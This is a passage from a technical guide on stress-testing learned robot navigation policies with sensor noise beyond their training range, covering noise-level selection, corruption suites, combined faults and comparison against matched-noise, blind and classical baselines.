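Joshi and colleagues also tried a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes, and a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction of the drone's motion. With a filter, the policy trained without noise succeeded in about 30% of episodes at a noise level of 3.0 m, and the one trained at 0.1 m stayed near 70% at every noise level. Neither filter helped against bias, since smoothing leaves a constant error unchanged. With the Kalman filter, the policy trained at 1.0 m did poorly at every noise level, perhaps because the filter removed noise the policy had come to depend on.

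Adding noise could offset a bias. With a bias of 0.12 m, the success rate of the policy trained with 0.1 m of noise rose from about 35% to over 70% when the researchers added independent noise of 0.1 m. For the policy trained without noise, a bias of 0.20 m reduced the success rate to zero, and adding noise of 1.2 m brought it back above 40%.

The small goal may explain part of this. A drone with a constant position error flies to a point beside the goal, and if it hovers there outside the 0.10 m radius, the episode fails. Added noise makes it wander, which may carry it into the goal by chance. The noise would then raise the success rate without improving obstacle avoidance. This can't be the full explanation, because a bias of 0.11 m on both axes shifts the drone by 0.16 m, and the policy trained at 0.1 m still coped with that. The paper reports only success rates, so we can't tell how many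 failures were collisions.

The researchers repeated part of the test on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, with five flights per setting. With 0.1 m of noise and no filter, the policy trained without noise reached the goal twice, and the one trained at 0.1 m reached it all five times. With either filter, both policies succeeded every time. With a bias of 0.15 m, both failed in all five flights. When the researchers added 0.8 m of noise to the bias, both succeeded in all five, but with 1.3 m of noise they succeeded in only one of their ten flights combined. Five flights per setting are enough to show differences this large. But cameras in the room tracked the drone precisely and software added the errors, so the flights tested the drone's real motion and not the errors of a real sensor.

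### When real errors persist

*BCNav* compared artificial noise with the output of an actual estimator. Its sound-seeking robot steers by depth images and a bearing, the estimated direction of the source. In training, the error of each bearing came from the mixture

ε ~ (1 − p) N(0, σ²) + p U[−π, π],

with σ = 0.17 rad, about 10°, and p = 0.15. In other words, 85% of bearings had Gaussian errors and the other 15% pointed in a random direction. The simulator drew each error independently.

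The researchers then varied σ, kept p at 0.15 and ran 463 episodes in 100 simulated buildings not used in training. Success was 96.5% for σ up to 15° and fell to about 75% beyond 30°. They say it fell because the bearing no longer carries information and the robot falls back on avoiding obstacles. This is doubtful, at least near 30°. Independent errors of that size still leave the bearing correct on average, and a robot with no idea of the direction would be unlikely to come within 1 m of the source in three out of four episodes. Testing a blind policy, one that receives no bearing, would settle whether the bearing still helps.

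It is also unclear whether this curve measures extrapolation. The paper gives only one training value for σ and concludes that the curve predicts success "without retraining", which suggests that a single policy was tested at every noise level. But it also describes "matched training/evaluation conditions", which could mean that p was 0.15 in both cases or that the researchers trained a separate policy for each σ. If there was one policy, it withstood 1.5 times its training σ with almost no failures and did much worse beyond three times. If there were several, each was tested at its own training level, and the curve doesn't measure extrapolation. A single policy is more likely, but anyone who relies on the 15° limit should check the published code.

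When the researchers replaced the artificial errors with bearings estimated from simulated sound, success fell sharply, to 71.1%. The size of the errors doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the policy had trained with errors of about the same average size. In a separate test on 8,000 pairs of source and microphone positions, the estimator's mean absolute error was 21.7°. The training noise has a mean absolute error of about 20°, of which the random bearings contribute 13.5° and the Gaussian ones nearly 7°. The two figures come from different sets of buildings, so the match is only approximate.

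The main difference was that the errors persisted. *BCNav* attributes most of the failures to places where a wall blocked the sound's direct path. There the estimate stayed wrong for many steps in a row, and the robot followed it. On a real robot, with ten trials per setting, success was 100% in an open room and a straight corridor. It was 70% in the open room with obstacles added, mainly because the robot hit things outside its camera's view. It was only 20% when the source was around a corner, where the bearings kept pointing toward the walls. A test with time-correlated bearing errors would probably have revealed this weakness before anyone built the sound simulation.

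### What the corruption suites cover

A tester can borrow kinds of noise from published suites, which apply a fixed list of faults to a robot's input. Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) assembled an early suite, *ROBUSTNAV*, with seven camera faults and four motion faults. They trained agents in a clean simulation and then tested them in 15 unfamiliar apartments.

One agent, which steered to given coordinates using a color camera and an error-free position signal, succeeded in 98.8% of 1,100 clean episodes. At the highest severity, low light reduced this only to 94.4%, but grainy speckle noise reduced it to 67.4% and dirt on the lens to 33.6%. An image-recognition network, by contrast, performed better with dirt than with speckle noise. A tester therefore can't pick the most dangerous faults from their effect on image recognition. A similar agent with an additional, undisturbed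 depth camera succeeded in 98.9% of episodes despite the dirt, so it seems to have relied mainly on depth.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared constant and random errors in the robot's movements. Success was only slightly lower with constant errors (92.8%) than with random ones (94.7%). This doesn't contradict the drone results, because the agent could use the error-free position signal to see where each movement had taken it and correct the next one. If the position signal itself had been biased, the agent would have had no accurate reference for these corrections.

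They advised other researchers to keep the test faults out of training so that they stay new to the agent. Random crops and color changes are ordinary training variations, not test faults, and their effect was mixed. Training with them raised success with a narrowed field of view from 42.5% to 71.7%, but lowered success with dirt on the lens from 33.6% to 23.9%. Adding one kind of variation to training can therefore make a policy less robust to another kind.

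*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) added depth-camera faults, which the earlier suite lacked. Its suite has eight color-camera faults, four depth-camera faults and five kinds of altered instructions. The team ran it on seven published agents that either follow directions in everyday language or search for an object. The four agents below all use depth. Multipath errors occur when light from the depth camera bounces off several surfaces before it returns.

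| Agent | Success with clean depth | With Gaussian noise | With multipath errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM handled color-camera faults best of the seven agents, keeping an average of 94% of its clean success rate, but it failed completely with Gaussian depth noise. Someone who had tested only color-camera faults would have chosen VLFM without discovering this. Failure with one depth fault also didn't predict failure with another. Rounding the depth values to a few coarse steps barely affected VLFM or L3MVN, whose success rates stayed at 49% and 51%.

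Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise caused the collapse by corrupting the maps these agents build from depth. Independent errors can average out, but only if the software averages them. If a map instead keeps every false obstacle it records, brief errors have lasting effects.

*NavTrust* sets the strength of each fault on a scale from 0 to 1, and its main tests use 0.5 or 0.6. These numbers aren't distances, and noise at 0.5 may not be as severe as missing data at 0.5, so the suite can't show which kind of fault is worse in general. *NavTrust* also summarizes each agent by the average share of its clean success that it keeps. L3MVN's average over the four depth faults works out at 56%, which hides the drop from 50% to 2%. Results for each kind of fault should therefore appear separately.

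Jiang and colleagues then trained ETPNav on the faults themselves, either giving every frame a randomly chosen fault or keeping a single fault for a whole episode. The episode-long version did better with Gaussian depth noise (59% success against 33%) but worse with missing data (25% against 51%), so the effect of fault duration in training depended on the type of fault. These tests no longer measure extrapolation, because the policy had already trained on the faults.

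### Choosing kinds for a particular robot

Neither suite contains lidar faults, so the tester of the example robot has to examine the sensor itself. A simple way to start is to park the robot in front of a flat wall, measure the true distances and record a few minutes of scans. The average error is the bias, and comparing successive scans shows how long errors persist. The recording also shows whether neighboring beams err together, how often a reading is wildly wrong and how long any gaps last. The tester should repeat this with dark, shiny and transparent surfaces, because a sensor that is accurate on a painted wall can fail on glass.

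For the example robot, a reasonable first set would be stronger independent noise, positive and negative bias, time-correlated noise with ρ = 0.9, false short readings, and gaps in the scans. Testing each in its own series of runs, with the other errors held at a stated level, makes it possible to identify the cause of a failure. Combinations come next, starting with faults that share a cause at the site. For instance, dust in a hall would probably cause false short readings and missing beams at the same time.

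## Choosing the noise levels

Each kind of noise on the tester's list needs a scale of levels. The tester bases this scale on four values: zero noise, the highest noise level used in training, the real sensor's error, and the clearance the task allows.

### Four anchors

A run without sensor noise provides the baseline for measuring how much performance drops at each noise level. It can also expose a policy that has come to depend on noise, like the drone policy that failed when given its exact position. Beyond the highest noise level used in training, the policy has to extrapolate.

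A tester can take the sensor's error from its datasheet, but a recording made at the site is better because a datasheet usually describes a new sensor under good conditions. The error under bad conditions needs to be measured separately. In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026), a drone flew down a 28 m corridor with the infrared projector of its depth camera switched off, and on average 25% to 30% of the depth pixels were degraded. A tester with a similar camera could start from that share instead of guessing how many pixels to corrupt. For the example robot, suppose that recordings in front of a wall give a σ of 0.05 m in clean air and 0.15 m in a dusty hall. The noise in the dusty hall is then outside the training range.

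The last anchor is the clearance. The example robot is 0.60 m wide and drives along a corridor 1.00 m wide, which leaves 0.20 m on each side. If a bias makes a wall read 0.20 m too far away, a robot that seems to have 0.20 m to spare is already touching it. Independent noise does less harm. If the robot follows the earlier rule of correcting one fifth of its reading at each step, its position has a standard deviation of σ/3, which is 6.7 cm at σ = 0.20 m, or a third of the clearance. At σ = 0.40 m, the standard deviation is 13 cm. Without walls, the robot would then be beyond its clearance at about 13% of steps, so in the corridor it would soon hit a wall. A learned policy may average out more or less of the noise than this rule does, so the calculation only suggests which noise levels might cause failures.

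### How far the scale should extend

The scale needs levels inside the training range because performance may decline before noise exceeds that range. Suppose the example robot succeeds in 95% of episodes without noise, 80% at 0.10 m and 70% at 0.20 m. Noise it trained on then accounts for 15 of the 25 points lost. A tester who skipped 0.10 m would attribute all 25 points to extrapolation instead of 10. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested walking policies first on the ranges used in training and then on gradually harder scenarios.

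The noise levels should increase until the policy clearly fails. In *Embodied-Navigator*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that picks a point in a camera image and uses the measured depth there to decide where to drive. They multiplied that depth by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.2. At 0.2, the highest level tested, success had fallen only from 66.2% to 63.4%. The simulator also moved any impassable destination to the nearest valid point, so a bad depth reading couldn't send the robot into a wall. The test shows that the system tolerates noise up to 0.2 with that protection, but it doesn't show the noise level at which the system fails.

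Díez and Aznar tested two controllers for a group of four robots exploring a corridor divided into 22 sectors. They added noise of 5%, 10% and 15% of the signal range to both controllers' camera images.

| Controller | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the cross-entropy method | 20.38 | 20.61 | 20.66 | 19.97 |
| Trained with CMA-ES | 19.44 | 18.65 | 15.58 | 9.81 |

Each figure is the average number of sectors explored over 100 episodes. Both training methods repeatedly vary a network's weights and favor the versions that score best. Testing at the same three noise levels revealed the second controller's weakness but did not find the first one's limit. If the researchers had stopped at 5%, the two would have looked about equally robust.

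Sometimes performance does not decline anywhere in a sweep. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) gave a legged robot more missing and false depth points than it had in training. The robot's success rate did not fall and sometimes rose slightly, perhaps because greater uncertainty made it more cautious. It struggled on some terrain, such as high obstacles, when the researchers disabled a front camera. How many false points it can tolerate is still unknown.

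### Stating and spacing the levels

Each noise level should be stated in physical units and as a multiple of the highest level used in training. A buyer can compare 0.20 m with a sensor's error or a doorway's width, and a developer can see from the multiple how far the policy is extrapolating. Percentages of the signal range, as used in the swarm test, don't directly allow either. For a lidar that measures up to 10 m, 5% is half a meter.

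Neither multiples of the training edge nor standard deviations are comparable between kinds of noise. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point about standard deviations with a simulated running robot, where noise with the same σ was added to either its observations or its actions. Multiples also can't be used when the training edge is zero. The example robot never trained with a bias, so the tester has to base the bias levels on the clearance. Reasonable levels would be ±0.05, ±0.10, ±0.15 and ±0.20 m, followed by larger ones if the robot still succeeds.

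A tester can space noise levels linearly, by adding a fixed amount at each step, or multiplicatively, by multiplying by a fixed factor. With linear steps of 0.10 m, going from 0.10 to 0.20 m doubles the noise, but going from 0.70 to 0.80 m adds only 14%. Doubling from 0.05 m reaches 0.80 m in five levels, though the tester has to add zero separately. Multiplicative spacing therefore suits a first search, when the tester has little idea where the policy will fail. Linear spacing is better once the tester knows that performance drops within a narrow interval.

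In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) test simulated robot arms at disturbance levels that double at each step and are tied to physical measurements. They set a fixed scale for each disturbance and test at 2, 4 and 8 times that scale. For errors in carrying out commands, they chose the scale so that the three levels displace the arm's hand by about 10, 20 and 40 mm, which lets readers convert severity into millimeters.

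A tester can also start with a few widely spaced noise levels, then add more around the point where the success rate drops. A grid from 0 to 0.80 m in steps of 0.05 m needs 17 levels. If the tester starts with 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 m and success drops sharply between 0.20 and 0.40 m, adding 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 m locates the drop just as precisely with eight levels in total. This saves less when the tester is comparing several policies, because each may fail at a different level and all of them should run at every level added, so a fixed grid is simpler in that case.

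### Searching by bisection

Bisection can refine the noise levels further. Suppose the tester wants to know the highest σ at which the example robot succeeds in at least 80% of episodes, and has found that it passes at 0.20 m and fails at 0.80 m. The tester next tries the midpoint, 0.50 m, then continues in the upper half of the interval if the robot passes and in the lower half if it fails. Five tests shrink the interval from 0.60 m to less than 0.02 m.

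Each pass or fail depends on a limited number of random episodes, so the search can settle on the wrong noise level. Suppose the true success rate declines slowly, from 82% at 0.30 m to 75% at 0.50 m, which puts the real limit at about 0.36 m. With 20 episodes at 0.50 m, the robot has a 41% chance of succeeding at least 16 times and passing. If it passes, the search discards everything below 0.50 m and ends with an interval 2 cm wide that is at least 14 cm too high. With 200 episodes, the chance of this mistake falls to about 6%.

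If success drops steeply, the tester is likely to misjudge only noise levels very close to the limit. Before trusting the result, the tester should run fresh episodes at both ends of the final interval and at a few levels further away. These extra levels also help check that success only falls as noise rises, an assumption required for bisection but not for a grid.

### A grid for the example robot

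The example robot gets a fixed grid of eight levels for independent noise.

| σ | Multiple of training edge | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | Baseline |
| 0.05 m | 0.5 | Middle of the training range; lidar in clean air |
| 0.10 m | 1 | Training edge |
| 0.15 m | 1.5 | Lidar in the dusty hall |
| 0.20 m | 2 | Equal to the clearance |
| 0.30 m | 3 | Narrows the gap between 0.20 and 0.40 m |
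| 0.40 m | 4 | Twice the clearance |
| 0.80 m | 8 | Expected failure |

Five of the noise levels run from 0.05 to 0.80 m, each double the one before. The other nonzero levels cover the cases where the result matters most, which are the site's measured noise and the range between one and two times the clearance, where the steering calculation predicts trouble.

The highest noise level, σ = 0.80 m, adds a bias as well as stronger noise because the software clips negative readings to zero. When the robot is in the middle of the corridor, the nearest point of each wall is 0.50 m from its center. At σ = 0.80 m, about 27% of readings of that point would be negative. Clipping them removes the largest negative errors and makes the average reading 0.13 m too long. At σ = 0.20 m, clipping affects only 0.6% of these readings. The 0.80 m level is therefore useful for confirming that the policy fails,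 but the exact success rate there means little. If the robot still does well at 0.80 m, the tester should first check that the noise reaches the network, and then add higher levels.

### One camera system, four different limits

Steinmetz and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on the obstacle-mapping network of VINE, their room-camera system. They varied one quantity at a time, from inside its training range to beyond it, and set the other noise sources to zero. Camera positions varied within their training range throughout. Each test set had 1,000 observations of rooms with unfamiliar obstacle layouts, and the results are averages over three separately trained networks.

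The score is again intersection over union (IoU), the area where predicted and true obstacles overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect map scores 1. A predicted box of the right size, 50 cm wide, but 5 cm to one side of the real box scores 0.82.

| Quantity varied | Training range | IoU beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reported camera pose | σ of 7.5 cm per axis, about 5° of rotation | 0.873 at four times the training noise, down from 0.912 |
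| Offset of the point the camera faces | Up to 0.1 m | Above 0.90 up to 0.3 m |
| Zoom scale | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.89 at 0.85, 0.68 at 0.7 |
| Camera position | Up to 2.0 m from the middle | 0.88 at 2.5 m, 0.48 at 3.0 m |

The network coped with four times the pose noise (about 30 cm and 20°) but not with 1.5 times the camera distance, so a single statement such as "robust to twice the training range" would be wrong. The drop with camera distance could begin anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m, which shows the value of testing intermediate distances.

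These scores measure only map accuracy, and the researchers did not run navigation episodes at the raised noise levels. They did show that map accuracy affects navigation. A conventional path planner reached the goal in 99.9% of episodes with the true map and 94.4% with the map estimated from one camera. But IoU has no fixed relationship to the success rate. In realistic rooms with familiar furniture, the two-camera version had an IoU of 0.840 and the robot succeeded in 90.8% of episodes. With unfamiliar furniture, IoU was only slightly lower, at 0.807, but success fell to 77.2%. Obstacle sizes differed too, so the lower IoU may not explain the whole drop. Still, we can't infer from an IoU of 0.873 how often the robot would have reached its goal.

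### Several noise sources at once

The sweep also tested each error separately, while a badly installed camera may have all of them at once. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With five noise sources at six levels each, including zero, testing one source at a time takes 26 settings (one without noise and five for each source), while testing every combination takes 6⁵ = 7,776. At 500 episodes per setting and one second of computing per episode, testing one source at a time takes 3.6 hours and testing every combination takes 45 days.

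Testing one sensor at a time doesn't reliably predict the effect of degrading several at once. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* tested its networks with both cameras and lidar, with each alone, and with neither, which is few enough combinations to run them all. The MobileNet network lost 2.8 points of success without lidar, 30.0 points without cameras, and 45.4 points without either, more than the sum of the separate losses. The SmallWorld network lost 17.4 and 35.8 points in the separate tests and 52.6 points without either sensor, almost exactly the sum. Each sensor can compensate for the loss of the other, but how much it does so depends on the network. These tests removed whole sensors, so they don't show how moderate noise levels combine.

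Work on robot arms gives more extreme examples. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reported that pairs of perturbations interact. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), five policies succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under each of four perturbations alone, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of them. As the paper points out, some loss is expected even if the perturbations don't interact. But if a policy succeeds 70% of the time under one perturbation and 94% under another, independent failures would leave a success rate of about 66%, not 12%. However, the evaluation used eight tasks, and all five policies ended up near 12.5%, or one task in eight, so the combinations may have made most of the tasks impossible for any policy.

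An average can also hide the effect of combining disturbances. Sawada and Kasahara ran 400 matched cases, each applying the same disturbances from the same starting state, first separately and then together. At the middle severity, one policy failed under the combination in 13.5% of cases although it had survived every disturbance alone. In another 13.75%, it succeeded under the combination although it had failed under at least one disturbance alone, so the two changes almost cancelled in the average. Some of these reversals may be chance, since a small difference can decide a close attempt. Repeating the evaluation gave similar rates for the policies that act randomly, but purely random reversals would also produce stable rates. Still, the design adds only one combined setting to a set of single tests.

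*NavOne* (2026) also limits the number of settings to test. It corrupts a robot's map with wrong object labels, flipped obstacle cells and color noise, and raises all three together, so six levels require only six settings, instead of the 216 needed to cover every combination. The resulting curve shows how much combined noise the policy withstands, but not which type of noise causes the failures.

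Space-filling samples are a compromise between single tests and the full set. The tester picks, say, 100 combinations spread evenly over the possible levels of all five sources. One method, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each source's range into 100 equal slices, picks a value in each slice, and shuffles the values separately for each source. The first combination takes the first value from every shuffled list, and so on. The 100 combinations therefore test each source at 100 different levels. A statistical model fitted to the results can estimate which sources matter most and which pairs make each other's effects worse.

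The sample can miss a small region where the policy fails, and it rarely includes combinations in which every source is near the end of its range. Each combination has a 1 in 243 chance of having all five sources in the top third of their ranges, so a sample of 100 will probably contain none. The tester should add the important combinations by hand, including one with every source at the limit of its training range and one with every source at the level measured on site.

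### Fixing the levels in advance

A tester who chooses noise levels while watching the results can, even unintentionally, stop just before the policy fails or add levels where it happens to do well. *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a simulated running robot with noise added to its actions, and its table stops at σ = 0.10, where the average reward had fallen from 4,609 to 2,813. At 0.20, the robot collapsed, averaging 1,659 falls compared with 164 without noise. The paper reports this in its text but leaves it out of the table as "a known out-of-regime failure mode". Because the robot was retrained at each level, this wasn't an extrapolation test, but the same omission from an extrapolation test would remove the most important result.

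Sawada and Kasahara avoided the problem by generating all starting states and disturbances before they evaluated any policy. A tester who follows this approach can still refine the noise levels if they write down the rule beforehand, for example "add three equally spaced levels between the last pass and the first failure". The report should then include every level tested.

A noise level can also become less useful for testing extrapolation if the developer has used it to choose between policies. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the example robot's policy at 0.20 m, with 100 episodes each, and keeps the best. Even if all ten have a true success rate of 70%, the best will score about 77% on average, by luck. If the versions differ, the developer has selected the one that suits 0.20 m. In either case, the level has influenced the choice of policy, although no training episode contained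 it. Retesting the chosen policy on new episodes at 0.20 m would remove the effect of luck on its score, but the policy would still have been selected using that level. An extrapolation test of the chosen policy should therefore use levels above 0.20 m, or a kind of noise that played no part in development.

The same applies when a policy is trained on the disturbances used in the test, as with the *NavTrust* faults. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained one policy on five families of disturbances, and the policy's average success under those disturbances rose from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks left out of that training. This shows that the policy could transfer what it had learned to other tasks, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a stronger or different disturbance.

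## Separating a failure to extrapolate from noise that no policy could overcome

Suppose again that the example robot's success rate falls from 80% at 0.10 m, the highest noise level it was trained on, to 70% at 0.20 m. The policy may extrapolate badly, but driving with a noisier lidar is also harder. Even a policy trained at 0.20 m would probably do worse there than at 0.10 m. The degradation curve, which plots success rate against noise level, combines both effects. To separate them, the tester has to run other policies on the same noisy readings.

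### Comparison policies

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Policy trained without noise | Whether the training noise helped |
| Matched-noise policy, trained at the noise level of the test | How much of the loss training can recover |
| Blind policy, trained without the sensor | How much success doesn't depend on the sensor |
| Classical planner on the same noisy readings | Whether a hand-written method can still use them |
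| Tested policy behind a filter | Whether smoother readings restore success without retraining |

Every policy should face the same starts, goals and obstacles, so that none gets easier episodes. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* did this by testing every network on the same 500 random seeds. The matched-noise policy also needs the same network architecture, reward and amount of training as the tested policy. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could explain a difference in success.

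The filter needs the most care. Suppose the example robot drives at 0.5 m/s and scans ten times a second. At σ = 0.20 m, averaging the last four scans reduces independent noise to 0.10 m, the level the policy was trained on. If success recovers, the readings still contained enough information to navigate, and the policy failed because the input was unfamiliar. But the averaged scan is 0.15 s old, so a wall ahead appears 7.5 cm too far away. At σ = 0.40 m, the filter would need 16 scans, and the delay error would be 37.5 cm, more than the robot's radius. Successive averages also share most of their scans, which makes the remaining noise time-correlated. If the policy still fails with the filter, the filter itself may therefore be the cause.

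### The extrapolation gap

Write S(σ) for a success rate at noise level σ. The extrapolation gap is the matched-noise policy's success rate minus the tested policy's:

G(σ) = S_matched(σ) − S_tested(σ).

The table gives invented results for the example robot. Each matched figure comes from a separate policy trained only at that noise level.

| σ | Tested policy | Matched-noise policy | Gap (points) | Blind policy |
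|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 95% | 95% | 0 | 20% |
| 0.10 m | 80% | 83% | 3 | 20% |
| 0.20 m | 70% | 79% | 9 | 20% |
| 0.40 m | 35% | 60% | 25 | 20% |
| 0.80 m | 12% | 22% | 10 | 20% |

The tested policy already trails the matched-noise policy by 3 points at 0.10 m, the edge of its training range, where it isn't extrapolating. The matched-noise policy specialized in 0.10 m, while the tested policy had to learn every level from 0 to 0.10 m. Between 0.10 and 0.20 m, the matched-noise policies lose 4 points and the tested policy loses 10, so the gap grows by 6. About 6 of the 10 points are therefore due to extrapolation and 4 to the harder task.

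At 0.80 m the gap is smaller than at 0.40 m, although the tested policy does far worse. A small gap means only that matched training doesn't help much, so a report should give the success rates alongside the gap. The tested policy also does worse than the blind policy at 0.80 m, so this robot would do better if it ignored its lidar.

The readings may still be useful at 0.80 m of noise, even though the matched-noise policy does hardly better there than the blind one. A robot that stood still for 64 scans could average independent noise of 0.80 m down to 0.10 m, apart from the bias that clipping adds. Unless the time limit is too short for such stops, a better policy probably exists, and training didn't find it.

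Matching only the size of the noise isn't enough. When the policies in *VLD* used the real camera-based distance estimate, those trained on a simulation of its errors beat those trained on scene-independent errors by 54 and 65 points. The more successful policies, unlike the others, had learned to look around periodically, which gave the estimator new views that might contain clues to the goal. A tester who matched only the standard deviation would probably have trained a policy without this habit and blamed the estimator for its failure.

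### When training under heavy noise fails

Results can be hard to interpret when a policy is trained and tested with the same noise, as one experiment shows. In *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to drive to given coordinates in a 150 m² office. The robot received a color image and the goal's position relative to the robot's estimated position. At each step it could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left or right, or stop. An episode lasted at most 200 steps and succeeded only if the robot stopped within 0.20 m of the goal.

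The researchers added Gaussian errors to the position estimate, to the robot's movements, or to both. They first trained a policy without noise, then fine-tuned copies of it at each noise level, keeping the image-processing part of the network fixed. They tested every policy on the same 1,000 episodes.

| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
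| None | 99.1% | – | – |
| Position estimate, small (0.20 m, 7°) | 89.1% | 93.8% | 4.7 |
| Position estimate, medium (0.40 m, 15°) | 56.6% | 79.1% | 22.5 |
| Position estimate, large (0.80 m, 30°) | 18.7% | 41.3% | 22.6 |
| Position estimate and movements, small | 87.4% | 89.5% | 2.1 |
| Position estimate and movements, medium | 51.0% | 52.9% | 1.9 |
| Position estimate and movements, large | 16.2% | 27.9% | 11.7 |

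With large noise in both, the policy trained without noise lost 82.9 points, and training with matching noise recovered only 11.7 of them. There are signs that the training itself fell short, so the harder task may not account for all of the other 71.2 points.

Medium movement errors alone were almost harmless, and the policy trained with them succeeded in 97.4% of episodes. Yet adding them to medium position noise cut the matched policy's success from 79.1% to 52.9%, while the policy trained without noise lost only 5.6 points. The combination may itself be harder, because a robot that doesn't know exactly how far it has moved can't easily combine readings from different places. Fine-tuning on both kinds of noise may also have produced a poor policy. Testing the policy fine-tuned on position noise alone with both kinds of noise could have helped settle this. A score well above 52.9% would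 have shown that the matched policy had not reached the limit of the task.

The tight success radius allows a rough calculation of what was possible with large position noise alone. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.80 m along each axis, a single reading places the robot within 0.20 m of its true position only about 3% of the time. The average of n independent readings does so with probability

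1 − exp(−n · 0.20² / (2 · 0.80²)),

which is 39% for 16 readings and 95% for 96. The robot could have collected that many near the goal by turning left and right on the spot, and its network had a memory in which to combine them. If the simulator drew a new error at every step, a policy that far exceeds 41.3% therefore probably exists. The matched policy's average final distance from the goal was only 0.26 m, so many of its failures must have been near misses that a few more readings might have prevented.

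Training with noise made the results worse when real photographs of the office replaced rendered images. With small noise in both the position estimate and the movements, the policy trained without noise succeeded in 78.8% of episodes and the policy trained with matching noise in 62.7%. With large noise, the rates were 18.7% and 11.8%. The policy trained without noise still handled large noise poorly, but its higher success rates show that a matched policy's performance is not an upper bound on what is achievable at a given noise level. Rosano and colleagues suggest that the task was harder with real images and needed more sophisticated ways of handling noise.

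The drone policy trained with 1.0 m of noise, described earlier, likewise did worse at that noise level than the policy trained with 0.1 m. The learning method also matters, even when training and testing use the same noise. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, two methods learned only by treating the places a robot happened to reach as its goals, and both stopped working as the noise grew. A third method, which also learns from failures, got worse gradually but kept learning. A tester who used either of the first two could have concluded that the noise made the task impossible.

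A tester can strengthen the matched-noise policy by starting from the tested policy, raising the noise in stages and training until success stops improving. The tested policy should then get the same amount of extra training at its original noise levels. Otherwise, part of the gap between the two policies may be due to longer training.

### What a better policy proves

If any policy succeeds at a given noise level, then success at that level is possible, whatever noise the policy trained on. The tester can therefore compare the tested policy with whichever comparison policy performs best at that level, not only with the matched one. The gap between them is a lower bound on how much the tested policy could improve, because an even better policy may exist.

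*NavOne* allows such a comparison. The system plans a whole route in one step from a map of a building and a written instruction. The researchers trained one version on clean maps and another with 10% map corruption, then tested both on 1,003 episodes in unfamiliar buildings. An episode succeeds if the route ends within 3 m of the goal.

| Map corruption in the test | Trained on clean maps | Trained with 10% corruption | Difference (points) |
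|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.1% | 48.3% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 44.8% | 47.4% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 43.6% | 46.9% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 36.8% | 44.2% | 7.4 |
| 30% | 29.7% | 42.0% | 12.3 |

For the version trained on clean maps, the 10% row gives an extrapolation gap of 3.3 points. No version was trained at 20% or 30%, so the table has no matched result at those levels. But the second version's result at 30% shows that at least 12.3 of the 17.4 points the first version lost there were recoverable, so the corrupted maps still held most of the information the planner needed.

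The second version was itself extrapolating at 20% and 30%, and its gap to a version trained at those levels is unknown. But if corrupted maps don't make planning easier, such a matched version would be unlikely to beat the 48.3% that the second version reached on clean maps, so the gap at 30% is probably no more than about 6 points. When a curve falls this little, the tester can skip the matched training. *NavOne* plans only once, however, so its errors don't feed back through a control loop as lidar errors do.

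Training with noise helped at every noise level here, unlike in the 2020 experiment with real images. The paper attributes the advantage on clean maps to a regularizing effect of varied training maps, but the advantage was only about 12 episodes and may be chance.

### Classical planners on the same readings

A classical planner needs no training, so it can't fail because training went wrong. If it succeeds where the tested policy fails, the readings contain enough information to navigate. If it also fails, that is much weaker evidence that they don't, because planners differ in how they treat noise.

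*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) compared learned policies with two classical methods. An artificial potential field steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it. The dynamic window approach scores the speeds and turning rates the robot can reach next, partly by how much clearance they leave. AutoRL, the paper's own method, automatically searches for a good reward and network size for the learned policies.

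The robot had a 64-beam lidar with independent Gaussian noise. The paper gives σ as 0.3 m "unless otherwise specified" and lists no other level for training, so the policies were presumably trained at 0.3 m. The researchers then tested them among 20 moving obstacles with noise up to 1 m, about 3.3 times as high. The learned policies withstood the noise, but both classical methods succeeded much less often. The researchers repeated each simulated evaluation 100 times and show these results only as curves.

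The learned policies could still navigate with 1 m of noise, so the planners did not fail because the noise was too much for any policy. Chiang and colleagues explain that both planners calculate clearance directly from the readings, so a single false short distance can push the robot off course. The learned policies also received the last three or four scans, which they could average. Planners that filtered the readings first would have been a stronger comparison. In Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's 2026 work with a simulated race car, false short readings likewise hurt the planner more than the learned policy.

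The experiment doesn't measure an extrapolation gap, because no policy was trained at 1 m. But Chiang and colleagues report something close to a blind test for following a planned path. When they switched off the potential field's reaction to obstacles, the robot never succeeded among the moving obstacles, even though the obstacles tried to avoid it. That method therefore needed the lidar, which makes it less likely that the learned policies withstood the noise by ignoring their sensor.

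### Calculating an upper limit

A matched-noise policy can't provide an upper bound on reward, but for small problems one can be calculated. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) calculates a reward that no policy can exceed with a given noisy sensor. The calculation uses the reward available without the sensor and the amount of information that a reading carries about the robot's state.

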